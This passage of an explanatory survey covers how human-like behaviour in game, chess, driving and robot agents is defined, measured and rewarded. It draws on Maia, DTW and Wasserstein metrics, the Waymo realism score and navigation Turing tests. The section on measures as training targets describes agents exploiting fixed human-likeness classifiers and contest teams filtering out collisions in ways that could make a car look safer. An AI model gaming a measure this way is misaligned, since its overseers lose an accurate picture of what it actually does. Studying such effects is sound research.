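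The overshooting recording belongs to the human set by definition, but Luqman and colleagues attribute the overshoot to teleoperation rather than natural handling. If they are right, the judge was wrong about who made the movement but reasonably saw it as unlike how people move their own hands. "Human-like" can mean like a person using this equipment or like a person in everyday life, and a judge who has never worn a sensor glove will probably assume the latter.

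Judges also differ in their beliefs about what looks human. *Navigates Like Me* (2023), a study of how people judge movement through a video game, compared judges who were right more than 80% of the time with the rest. The less accurate judges were more likely to describe human-like agents as responsive to their surroundings, so an agent that conspicuously reacted to things might be especially convincing to them.

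The result also depends on how much the judge sees. One clip of an agent passing a pillar on the right looks normal, but ten such clips would look suspicious, because a person who chose a side at random each time would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of going right in all ten.

### Ruling out what no person would do

Lin doubts that anyone can write down what all human behaviour has in common. The dissertation borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of *family resemblance*, in which members of a family share overlapping features but no single feature is common to all of them. An agent that imitates one person may contradict what another person would reasonably do.

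Clearly inhuman behaviour is often easier to recognise than human-like behaviour. Lin's examples are shaking the camera rapidly, spinning aimlessly and repeating small movements without getting anywhere. The negative definition starts by excluding such behaviour. Designers can apply it without demonstrations, for instance by penalising an agent for returning to a state it left a few steps earlier.

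The definition also allows for originality. Suppose a chess master finds a brilliant sacrifice that nobody has played before in that position. The move is in no dataset, and a judge might well suspect that it came from a computer. Dziwniel and Lu mention that models of human play are used to detect cheating by flagging games that look too strong to be human. Under the negative definition, the move is acceptable because a person has just played it.

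The negative definition is too permissive. A program that always played the best move, at a sensible pace, would break no rule against shaking or spinning. A rule can also exclude things real people do. Lin accepts, for example, that people may go back and forth between similar views when deliberately looking around. Lin calls the definition a practical starting point, which seems about right.

The four definitions agree about the collision with the pillar and very little else:

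| Case | Membership | Distribution | Judge | Negative definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking into the pillar | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Always passing on the right | Yes | No | Yes, from one clip | Yes |
| Overshooting the target twice | Yes | Yes, at the demonstrators' rate | One judge said no | Yes |
| A brilliant, unrecorded move | No | Yes, if as rare as among people | Doubtful | Yes |
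| A blunder when short of time | Only if recorded | Yes, at the human rate | Not tested | Yes |

### Which people?

Applying any of these definitions requires choosing which people to compare the agent with. Lin trained agents for a racing game by rewarding them for reaching the same states as chosen players. Agents that followed the best demonstrations averaged 35.5 seconds a lap, close to a professional's 35.4, while those that followed overly cautious players took 52.0 seconds. Both kinds of agent resembled some players, but neither matched the average lap time across all the human players, which was 41.9 seconds.

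Chess is well suited to studying this question because websites record millions of games along with each player's *rating*, a number that measures skill. On Lichess, which supplies most of the data, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from players in one 100-point rating band, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900, and predicts best for players near that band. Maia Chess reports in *introducing maia* that the 1900 network matched over half the moves of 1900-rated players, but only 46% of those of 1100-rated players.

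Later versions of Maia use one network for players of all ratings. Maia-2, from 2024, sorts players into 11 rating categories (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which accepts any rating. It represents a rating as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, so a player rated 1500 is 70% the first and 30% the second. On a shared set of test positions, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Maia Chess offers an engine that can target ratings from 600 to 2600.

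Even Maia-3 models only some of what these players do. Its training data consists of blitz (fast) games and leaves out everything after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu's larger clock-aware model beat it by 1.3 percentage points across all positions and by 4.9 points in the most rushed ones.

Players within the same rating band still play differently from one another. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) took a Maia network and continued training it on the games of one person at a time. This raised accuracy by more than four percentage points on average, although they had expected it to make little difference. Given 100 games by an unknown player, the personal models identified the right person out of 400 in 98% of cases. The models could also identify players from their mistakes alone, so people at a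 similar level evidently make different mistakes.

Earlier personal models needed at least 5,000 games per player and did not work with about 1,000, according to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining search with models of human play. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes Maia4All, which adapts Maia-2 to individual players. It starts from the prototype player most similar to the individual and can work with about 20 games.

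### Why a model of a crowd can outplay its members

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, observed that the weakest Maia networks appear to play better than the people they imitate when run at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes a program stick to the moves to which it assigns the highest probability. The researchers attribute this to the players' individual mistakes averaging out.

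Suppose that in every position 60% of players find the good move and 10% make each of four different mistakes. A program that always plays the most common move in effect takes a vote among the players, so it never makes a mistake, even though the players it learned from make one in 40% of positions.

The vote helps only when mistakes are scattered. If 60% of players make the same mistake, the program makes it every time and does worse than they do. Voting also doesn't add skill that the network failed to learn. Jacob and colleagues report that the strongest of the original Maia networks plays clearly below the level of the players it imitates, except in very fast games. They suggest that stronger players plan further ahead, and found that adding search to the network makes it much stronger.

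The program could instead pick moves at random in the proportions that people play them. In the example, it would then make mistakes 40% of the time, as its players do. It still might not resemble any one of them, because it could choose one move like a cautious player and the next like a reckless one. Showing the network earlier moves should help, since they give some indication of what kind of player is making them. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when the model was also given the previous seven positions, even though the current position contains nearly everything that matters under the rules.

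### What human-likeness is not

*Human-level* performance means getting results as good as a person's. Chess sites often make an engine beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it can look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish with different limits to see whether the weaker versions better predicted the moves of weaker players. The stronger versions predicted moves better for players at almost every level. An engine can therefore lose as often as a beginner without making the moves a beginner would.

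*Human-compatible* behaviour is safe and works smoothly alongside people. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the local convention about who goes first, not one it worked out with copies of itself. Such a car could brake identically every time, which no person does, and still be easy to share the junction with. A faithful copy of an aggressive driver would be human-like but much less compatible. Monroe and colleagues use the term differently, applying it to chess programs that model how people play.

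*Predictable* behaviour is behaviour that an observer can forecast, which is different from behaviour that makes the agent's goal obvious early on. The agent that always passes the pillar on the right is easier to predict than a person. Even Maia-3, a specialised model, fails to match about 43% of people's moves. Making an agent more human-like can therefore make it harder to predict.

*Acting on human values* means doing what people want or would approve of. A chess player rated 1100 wants to keep their queen, but sometimes blunders it away. A faithful model of that player loses the queen about as often as the player does. An agent that acted on the player's wishes would keep it, even if that took a move the player would never find.

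## How human-likeness is measured

Researchers measure human-likeness either by computing how much an agent's recorded behaviour differs from people's or by showing clips to judges and asking which look human. The computation is easy enough to repeat after every training run, but each formula ignores differences that a spectator would notice at once. Judges notice more, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong about how people behave.

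### Dynamic time warping

Two people rarely do a task at the same pace, so a step-by-step comparison of their trajectories means little. If one of them pauses before grasping a door handle, every later step is out of line. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) deals with this by letting one step in either trajectory match several steps in the other. Let $d(x_i, y_j)$ be the distance between step $i$ of one trajectory and step $j$ of the other, and let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest total cost of matching the first $i$ steps of $x$ with the first $j$ steps of $y$. Then

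$$D(i,j) = d(x_i,y_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

with $D(0,0)=0$ and all other values on the border set to infinity. The three options inside the brackets are to advance along $x$ only, along $y$ only, or along both.

Take the sequences (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 2). Filling in $D$ row by row gives:

| | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
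| **2** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The DTW distance is 0, the number in the bottom right corner. The sequence that lingers at the start counts as identical to the one that does not, because both of its zeros match the same zero in the other sequence.

A hand that passed through a demonstrator's positions at half the speed could therefore have a DTW distance of zero. This matters because discounting and time limits push agents to move quickly, which barely changes the DTW distance. Pace can still affect the distance indirectly, since the total grows with the number of matched steps. Two hands that stay one centimetre apart have a distance of 100 after 100 steps and 200 after 200 steps.

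Guo and colleagues compute DTW between each agent trajectory and each human trajectory, then average the results, separately for states and actions. Only the states include the door or the hammer, so the agent that never drove in the nail could still score 0.92 for its actions.

### Wasserstein distance

The *Wasserstein distance* ignores sequence altogether. Picture each trajectory as a heap of sand, with one grain for every state it visited. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work means the amount of sand times how far it travels:

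$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, d(x_i,y_j)$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the sand that moves from $x_i$ to $y_j$, and the shares must use up all of $P$ and produce exactly $Q$. Each heap has a total weight of 1, however long the trajectory.

| Compared with (0, 1, 2) | What differs | DTW | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 2) | Lingers at the start | 0 | 0.25 |
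| (2, 1, 0) | Runs backwards | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2) | Takes twice as long throughout | 0 | 0 |

Wasserstein distance ignores order, so a hand opening a door and a hand closing it could have a distance of zero. It is sensitive to how long the agent spends in each place, which DTW misses, while DTW is sensitive to order. Guo and colleagues report both measures. Neither detects a uniform change of pace, so an agent that did everything a person does at twice the speed could score perfectly on both.

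### Turning a distance into a score

Raw distances are hard to compare across tasks, so Guo and colleagues rescale them:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{agent} - \text{human}}{\text{random} - \text{human}}$$

"Agent" is the distance between the agent's trajectories and the human test demonstrations, "random" is the same distance for an agent that moves at random, and "human" is the distance of the test demonstrations from each other. For states in the door task, the DTW distance is 193.2 for the humans and 643.8 for the random agent. An agent that combines RLPD with actions built from human movements has a distance of 302.2, so its score is 1 − (302.2 − 193.2)/(643.8 − 193.2), or 0.76.

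The score is negative whenever an agent is further from the demonstrations than the random agent is. Plain RLPD, at a distance of 673.0, scores −0.06, and SAC, at 820.1, scores −0.39. Both are much better at the task than the random agent, which never opens the door. The random agent's hand probably jitters near the starting position, which every demonstration also passes through, while a trained agent may move through postures that no person adopts.

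Guo and colleagues split the 25 human demonstrations into 22 for training and three for testing. The training demonstrations are at a distance of 285.1 from the test ones, so the same formula would give them a score of only 0.80, short of the top of the scale, even though people produced them too. Part of the cause may be how the researchers averaged the distances. If they applied their averaging formula unchanged to the three test demonstrations, three of the nine pairings compare a demonstration with itself and contribute zero. Leaving those out would raise the human figure from 193.2 to about 290, close to the 285.1 for the training set, and would raise the score of the agent at 302.2 from 0.76 to about 0.96.

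The scores are therefore more useful for ranking agents on one task than for measuring how human-like any of them is. Guo and colleagues also concede that the score does not capture the intent behind human behaviour.

### Why an average path can beat a real one

Suppose three people lift a hammer to heights of 2, 4 and 9 centimetres before a first tap. The table shows the mean squared distance from all three heights for an agent that copies one person exactly and for an agent that lifts the hammer to the average height.

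| Agent's height | Squared distances | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm (copies the first person) | 0, 4, 49 | 17.7 |
| 4 cm (copies the second) | 4, 0, 25 | 9.7 |
| 9 cm (copies the third) | 49, 25, 0 | 24.7 |
| 5 cm (the average) | 9, 1, 16 | 8.7 |

The average scores best, although nobody lifted the hammer to 5 centimetres. This happens whenever people differ. If their behaviour has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, an agent that does $x$ has an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2 + (x-\mu)^2$ from them. That distance is $\sigma^2$ for the average and, on average, twice as much, $2\sigma^2$, for a person picked at random. This is harmless for hammer heights, but the same arithmetic favours the average path, which runs into the pillar.

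The effect is smaller with plain distances, but it remains. If three people stand at the corners of a triangle with sides of one metre, the centre is 0.58 metres from each of them, while each person's average distance to the group is 0.67 metres, counting the zero distance to themselves.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, make a related objection to scoring simulated drivers by their distance from one recorded path. Several actions are usually realistic at any moment, and the recording contains only one. A common remedy is to let the simulator make several attempts and count only the closest, so that it can cover different realistic paths. In the 2023 contest, the entry with the best overall realism score had an average distance of 3.9 from the recorded paths, against 2.1 for a lower-placed entry, but the two were almost level when only the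 closest attempt was counted.

### Predicting the next move

Chess researchers usually measure move-matching accuracy rather than distance, since two moves are either the same or different. A program that always picks the most popular move scores higher on this measure than one that varies its moves as people do.

A likelihood measure corrects the bias of counting matches by averaging the loss used to train a behavioural clone. This loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the person's actual move. If 60% of players choose one move and 40% another, a model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67, while a model that puts 99% on the popular move has an average loss of 1.85.

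Both versions test the model only in situations that people reached. If each step is independent, a clone that matches 99% of a demonstrator's recorded actions has a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without departing from the demonstrator's behaviour. What it does after that departure does not affect its measured accuracy. *Navigates Like Me* objects that such measures involve no human evaluation, so they do not establish whether a person could tell the agent from a human player.

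### The Waymo realism score

Waymo, the self-driving car company, runs a benchmark that tests what simulated drivers do over several seconds, including the consequences of their own mistakes. A simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and a map. It must then produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Only one future was recorded, so the score depends on how probable that future looks in light of the 32 simulated ones. As Montali and colleagues describe it, the calculation has four steps:

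1. Measure nine features of each road user every tenth of a second. Four concern its speed and acceleration, three its distance from other objects and any collisions, and two its position relative to the edge of the road.
2. Sort the simulated values of each feature into bins, and treat the share in each bin as a probability.
3. Look up the probability of the recorded value at each time step, and take the geometric mean over the steps.
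4. Take a weighted average over the features, with collisions and road departures counting double, and then average over all the scenarios.

Even a simulator that replays the recorded future 32 times scores below 1, because the bins pool all the time steps. This pooling is meant to ensure that a simulated driver need not brake at exactly the recorded moment. If a car travels at 5 metres per second for half the time and at 10 for the other half, an exact replay puts half of the values in each bin. Every recorded speed then has a probability of 0.5, so the geometric mean is also 0.5. Across all features, the replay scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit.

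Like the Wasserstein distance, pooling discards some of the order in time. A car that slows down and then speeds up can have the same speed score as one that does the reverse, although their distances from other cars would usually differ.

Random positions scored 0.155 in 2023, cars that kept their speed and direction scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. On the 2024 version, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a simulator that moves cars by hand-written rules. Scores from different years are not comparable. According to its *Sim Agents* page, Waymo has since smoothed the speed estimates, changed how it detects collisions and added a feature that measures red-light running. There is no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges* page.

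The score rewards variety. Montali and colleagues found that 32 different futures from one model scored 11% better than 32 copies of its most likely one. The score does not measure driving skill. In Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison, the imitation model with the highest realism score had worse collision and completion rates than a self-play agent with a lower realism score.

### Why judges see two clips

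In a *paired test*, a judge sees a human clip and an agent clip and must choose which one a person made. If judges pick the agent in 50% of trials, they cannot tell the two apart. If a judge instead saw one clip and had to say whether a person made it, the result would depend on how readily the judge says yes. An agent would always fool a judge who calls every clip human, but in a paired test that judge could only guess and would be right half the time.

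A rate well above 50% would not be a better result than 50%. Judges who picked the agent as the human 80% of the time would be telling the two apart quite reliably but labelling them the wrong way round, perhaps because the agent moves more smoothly than any real player.

The more judgements a test collects, the closer to 50% a result must be to be consistent with guessing. If judges are guessing, the rate from $n$ independent judgements falls within about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$ of one half 95% of the time, or within 10 percentage points for 100 judgements. Guo and colleagues later showed 19 judges paired clips of the robot hand on four tasks. This gave 76 judgements per agent and a margin of about 11 points.

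### The Navigation Turing Test

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to walking through a commercial 3D video game. A character starts on an island, jumps across to a map of about 500 by 320 metres, and goes to one of 16 goals. Seven people supplied 140 recordings.

The researchers trained two reinforcement-learning agents with the same reward, which came mostly from getting closer to the goal and included a small penalty for every step. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene, which the researchers expected would make it move more like a person.

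Sixty employees of the researchers' company acted as judges, 30 for each agent. Each watched ten pairs of clips, matched by goal, and answered the question "Which video is more likely to be human?" Six pairs compared a person with an agent, and four compared the two agents. The researchers hid identifying information. They also trimmed the ends of the human clips, because players stood still for a moment before they stopped recording.

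Judges correctly picked the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one, so both agents failed to pass as human, but the symbolic agent was harder to detect. Yet when judges compared the two agents directly, they more often chose the hybrid as human. The preference was 78% among judges who had compared people with the hybrid agent and 62% among those who had compared people with the symbolic agent.

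The two groups saw different clips, which may explain some of this, but Devlin and colleagues matched the clips' characteristics and think that unlikely. They suggest that what judges have already seen affects their later choices. If so, a ranking of agents by human-likeness depends partly on which other agents were in the test.

### Classifiers in place of judges

Devlin and colleagues wanted an automatic substitute for judges, who cannot watch clips from every version of an agent as it trains. They trained six neural networks to tell human recordings from agent recordings. Some received the character's position at each step, others the video frames, a picture of the route from above, or a "bar code" that compressed each frame into a single line. The training data did not include the judges' answers.

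On new recordings, the six networks' accuracy ranged from 58% for the one that used the overhead picture to 85% for the two that used positions. Most judges had picked the person in every pair of a person and an agent, so a network that correctly identified the person also agreed with the majority of judges. All six networks did poorly at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like, and some of their rankings were opposite to the judges'.

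One of the two best networks classified each position separately, without information about order, and then took a majority vote, so it could not have responded to jerky turns or hesitation. It probably learned that agents go to places where players do not. That is enough to separate people from these agents but does little to show which agent looks more natural. This is a serious limitation because developers need to compare versions of an agent to improve it.

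In *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, Colbert (2022) also looked for an alternative to judging game characters by their skill and proposed a statistical framework for evaluating navigation.

### An agent that passed, and the reasons judges gave

In *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (2022), Zuniga, Milani and colleagues analysed hundreds of judgements of an agent that people could not reliably distinguish from a human player. *Navigates Like Me* (2023) describes such an agent in full. The agent's designers saw that the symbolic and hybrid agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They built a new version of the hybrid agent with a finer choice of turning angles and a reward that penalised each of these faults. The new agent took about as long as the earlier ones to reach the goal, so any difference in the judges' answers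 was unlikely to come from skill.

The researchers recruited judges online, 50 for each of the earlier agents and 92 for the new one. Each judge saw six pairs. An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50%.

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 67–100% | Failed |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 83–100% | Failed |
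| With added penalties | 92 | 50% | 50–50% | Passed |

The improvement is large, but the criterion is lenient. Each judge saw only six pairs, so the median moves in coarse steps, and a group whose members were right 55% of the time would usually still have a median of exactly three out of six. Having fewer judges also widens the interval, which makes the test easier to pass. The researchers checked for this by repeatedly drawing 50 of the 92 judges at random, and the agent passed every time. A stricter rule, with the whole interval between, say, 45% and 55%, would require nearly 400 independent judgements even if the observed rate were exactly 50%.

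All the judges of a given agent also watched the same six pairs of clips. Adding judges therefore makes the result for those clips more certain, but doesn't show how the agent moves in other clips.

Two researchers sorted a sample of 395 written explanations from judges by the reasons they contained. Smoothness of movement was the most common, making up about 40% of the reasons for calling a clip human-like and 49% of the reasons for calling one unlike a human. Judges also often mentioned whether the character seemed to have a goal and whether it responded to its surroundings. Some cited a feeling they could not explain, or how they themselves would play.

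Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often. Accurate judges tended to take it as a sign of a person, while inaccurate ones were more likely to take it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Familiarity with action games did not predict accuracy. Confidence was not a reliable guide either, since judges were equally unsure about the symbolic agent, which they usually detected, and the new agent, which they did not.

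The wording of the question caused confusion. Devlin and colleagues had asked which clip was more likely to be human, whereas this study asked which one "navigates more like a human would in the real world". One judge objected that a real person would be badly hurt by a jump in the clip. Another thought that briefly bumping into a wall was typical of a distracted player. Of 53 sampled answers, 11 clearly referred to playing a game, two clearly referred to real walking, and 40 could have meant either. The remark about the wall also counts against the designers' decision to penalise the winning agent for hitting walls.

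### When a measure becomes a training target

A measure of human-likeness works as evidence partly because the agent was not trained on it. An agent rewarded for a high score may find ways to raise the score without behaving more like a human.

Entrants in the Waymo contest faced this pressure even without reinforcement learning. Collisions count double in the score, and several teams added a step that discarded simulated futures containing them. Montali and colleagues point out that real drivers crash and have near misses, so this step removes some human behaviour. One team's method could also remove collisions caused by the self-driving car, which would make that car look safer than it was.

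Later researchers trained on the realism score directly. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) rejects distance from the recorded path as a reward because, if a simulated car has already drifted into danger, swerving back to that path may be the least realistic thing to do. The realism score avoids this problem but gives only one number for 32 futures, so it does not show which were good.

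They solve this by leaving out one future at a time and recomputing the score. Suppose there are three futures, and the score is 0.70 without the first, 0.72 without the second and 0.74 without the third. The average is 0.72, so the first future gets a reward of 0.02, the second gets 0 and the third gets -0.02. A future therefore gets a higher reward if it covers something the recorded driver did that the other futures missed.

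Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used the score as a reward for a model that had first learned to imitate recorded traffic. They expected this training to pull the model away from human data, so they penalised it for departing from the imitation model and afterwards trained it on imitation again to restore its fidelity to the recordings. The final model scored 0.7858 and ranked first on the 2025 leaderboard when they submitted it.

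The leaderboard uses the same formula as the reward, so the ranking shows only that the method raises the score. It does not show whether the simulated drivers also became more human in ways the features leave out, such as how they negotiate with a pedestrian at a crossing. Testing for that would require a measure not used in training, such as a paired test with judges.

Learned classifiers carry a greater risk because no one has specified which features they respond to. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers' output as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. For example, a classifier that relies mostly on the character's path would reward an agent for following a human player's route even if the agent spun the whole way.

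## Putting human-likeness into the reward

Agents shake and spin partly because doing so doesn't reduce their reward, and designers can change that by adding a term to the reward. They can write the term by hand, as a penalty for behaviour that people avoid, or they can train a classifier on recordings of people and reward the agent for behaviour that the classifier scores as human. A classifier can cover faults that the designer of a hand-written penalty didn't think of, but an agent can learn to exploit the classifier.

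### Giving an agent human limits

Fujii and colleagues built bodily limits into agents that played a Mario clone, as described in their project's final report, *Autonomous Generation of Human-like Behaviors of Video-Game Agents using Biological Constraints* (Katayose, 2016). They added noise and a delay of a few hundred milliseconds, and imitated fatigue by subtracting some reward each time an agent changed which keys it was pressing. They also made the agent try new actions more often in situations where it kept failing.

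Only the fatigue penalty is part of the reward. Noise and delay influence behaviour indirectly, by reducing the reward from risky play. An agent that sees the edge of a pit late and imprecisely does better if it leaves a margin.

Twenty people in their early twenties compared short clips of agents and human players. They rated an agent trained with the limits by Q-learning, a simpler forerunner of deep Q-learning, as more human-like than a beginner, an intermediate player and an expert, although the difference from the intermediate player was not statistically significant. Viewers said that the agent seemed to flinch and that it jumped higher than necessary, though nobody had programmed either habit. Without the limits, the same agent scored lower (0.29 against 0.66), but not significantly so. The limits did make a significant difference to A*, the search algorithm known for its inhuman timing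 in the Mario contests.

Morita and Hosobe (2023), in *Video Game Agents with Human-like Behavior using the Deep Q-Network*, applied these limits of noise, delay and fatigue to a stronger agent, which used deep Q-learning, and found that it still moved mechanically. They added a limit called confusion, which increases the noise and delay when many enemies or other objects are nearby. Ten people then rated one clip of each player on seven-point scales.

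| Player | Human-likeness | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, no limits | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| With noise, delay and fatigue | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| With confusion as well | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Human player | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Viewers still noticed that the agent rarely stopped, whereas the person seemed to pause and think. Designers could add another limit to make the agent pause, but only because someone had noticed the lack of pauses. The figures are rough because there were only ten raters and one clip per player. Confusion did not raise every agent's rating, and it lowered a Q-learning agent's from 4.0 to 3.6.

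### Penalising jerky actions

Roboticists often penalise abrupt changes of action, mainly to protect motors and save energy rather than to imitate people. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add this term to the loss that trains the policy:

$$\frac{k}{K}\,\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mu(s_t)-\mu(s_{t+1})\rVert^2\right]$$

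Here $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action in state $s$, $\lambda$ is the final strength of the penalty, and $k$ is the number of steps completed out of $K$ planned. The fraction $k/K$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the agent can learn what earns reward before it has to move smoothly. On a simulated four-legged robot trained with SAC, a measure of jerkiness fell from 2.29 to 0.56 with no loss of return.

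Ahn and colleagues note that subtracting such a penalty from the reward itself can backfire. Earlier researchers reported that it sometimes made agents jerkier when rewards were sparse.

Smoothness was also the reason judges gave most often when they decided whether a game character was human. But it is only a rough guide, because people make abrupt movements too. A penalty on sudden changes discourages a firm hammer blow as well as a pointless twitch.

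### Costs for shaking and spinning

Ho and colleagues wrote costs for the two faults they had noticed in agents playing 3D games. The *shaking cost* is the number of times the agent reverses direction in its last eight actions, divided by seven, the most reversals that eight actions can contain. A reversal is a left then a right, or a right then a left, with either nothing or only idle steps in between. The sequence left, right, idle, left, left, right, idle, idle has three reversals, so its cost is 3/7, or 0.43.

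The *spinning cost* is 1 whenever the agent completes a full turn and faces its original direction again. The total cost at step $t$ is

$$C(t) = C_{\text{shake}}(t) + \alpha\, C_{\text{spin}}(t)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much spinning matters compared with shaking.

The usual way to handle such costs is to maximise the return while keeping the total cost below a limit. If $J_v$ is the policy's expected return, $J_c$ its expected total cost and $c$ the limit, the problem is

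$$\max_\pi J_v(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le c$$

The designer has to choose $c$ before training, with little to go on. Collecting bananas takes some shaking, and nobody knows in advance how much. A limit that is too strict can stall learning, while a loose one leaves needless shaking in place. Ho and colleagues therefore swap the goal and the constraint:

$$\min_\pi J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_v(\pi) \ge V_{\text{th}}, \qquad V_{\text{th}} = 0.8\,V_{\max}$$

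$V_{\max}$ is the best return an agent achieves with no penalty on its behaviour. If $V_{\max}$ is 50, the new agent must reach at least 40 while shaking and spinning as little as possible. A designer can more easily decide how much of the score to give up than how many reversals a game requires.

### Switching the penalty on as the agent improves

To train an agent on this problem, Ho and colleagues turn the constraint into part of the reward. They use a standard technique called the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a charge for falling short of the floor. After simplification, the agent maximises $J_v$ minus $J_c$ times a weight of

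$$\frac{1}{\lambda + \mu\,(V_{\text{th}} - J_v)}$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed number and $\lambda$ changes during training. When the return is far below the floor, the denominator is large and the penalty is small. Close to the floor, the weight is about $1/\lambda$. If the return goes well above the floor, however, the denominator can reach zero.

Adaptive Behavioral Costs (ABC-RL) replaces this formula with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

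$$r'_t = r_t - \Lambda\, C(t), \qquad \Lambda = W \cdot \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{V_{\text{avg}} - V_{\text{th}}}{h}\right)$$

$W$ is the penalty's maximum weight, $h$ sets how gradually the penalty takes effect, and $V_{\text{avg}}$ is the average return over the last ten episodes. The table shows the weight for a floor of 40, with $W = 1$ and $h = 5$ chosen for illustration.

| Recent average return | 20 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
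|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the cost | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

While the agent plays badly, it can shake with almost no penalty. The penalty's weight grows as the agent gets better at the game. If the penalty then lowers the return, the weight falls so that the agent can recover. Ahn and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, grows on a fixed timetable whether or not the agent has learned anything.

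An agent's return can settle below the floor of 40 if the penalty is large enough, because half of the maximum penalty still applies at exactly 40.

### Results in the games

In Banana Collector, the agent gains a point for each yellow banana and loses one for each blue banana over 2,000 steps. Ho and colleagues compared an agent with no penalty, one with a constant weight of 1, one with the sigmoid weight, and one called AB-CPO that used the original formula. They trained each three times.

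The agent with no penalty scored highest and generally shook and spun the most. The constant penalty almost eliminated shaking, but it produced the lowest score, and by the end of training the agent spun about as much as before. Both adaptive agents scored slightly below the unpenalised one and almost never spun.

Eight people also played 80 games, and all four agents outscored them. According to the results section, AB-CPO shook about as much as the people, and both adaptive agents spun almost as rarely as the people. The paper's introduction gives a slightly different account, in which the agents spun a little more than people and shook less.

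The other tests used four games from DMLab-30, a collection of 3D environments. In a puzzle with keys and locked doors, and in a game about collecting good objects, ABC-RL cut shaking and spinning almost to zero and scored about as well as an agent with no penalty. In a laser-tag game the penalty mattered less, because the unpenalised agent stopped most of its shaking and spinning as it improved.

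ABC-RL had a weakness in the water maze, where the agent has to find a hidden platform and looking around helps. As the agent's score rose, the penalty also rose and discouraged it from looking around, so it found the platform less often and its score fell. Its performance fluctuated and ended up below that of the unpenalised agent, though above that of the agent with a constant penalty.

Lin, a co-author of the ABC-RL paper, later tried hand-written penalties for shaking and spinning on 14 DMLab games. The agent's penalty fell by at least 84% in every game, but its score also fell in nine. In a game about finding goal locations, the score dropped from 93.6 to 39.1. The score rose in the other five games, so some of the shaking had evidently hindered the agent.

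Lin also tested a more general penalty. A neural network sorts the game's images into a limited number of symbolic states, and the agent is penalised for returning to a state it visited in the previous eight steps. This method requires no definition of shaking and no knowledge of what the controls do. It reduced shaking and spinning in all 14 games, by between 7% and 99%, but lowered the score in eight of them.

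Ho and colleagues measured success by the same two penalties they had trained the agents to reduce, and did not ask judges whether the agents looked human. An agent could collect every banana while walking backwards and incur neither penalty. Better evidence comes from the navigation agent in *Navigates Like Me*, which passed as human with judges, but only after its designers had studied two earlier agents to learn which faults to penalise.

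### Letting a classifier supply the reward

In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which replaces the list of faults with a neural network called a discriminator. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, describe how it works. The training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
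2. Train the discriminator to distinguish these records from human demonstrations. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state and action came from a demonstration.
3. Give the agent a reward of $-\ln(1 - D(s,a))$ at each step.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to earn more of this reward, then start again.

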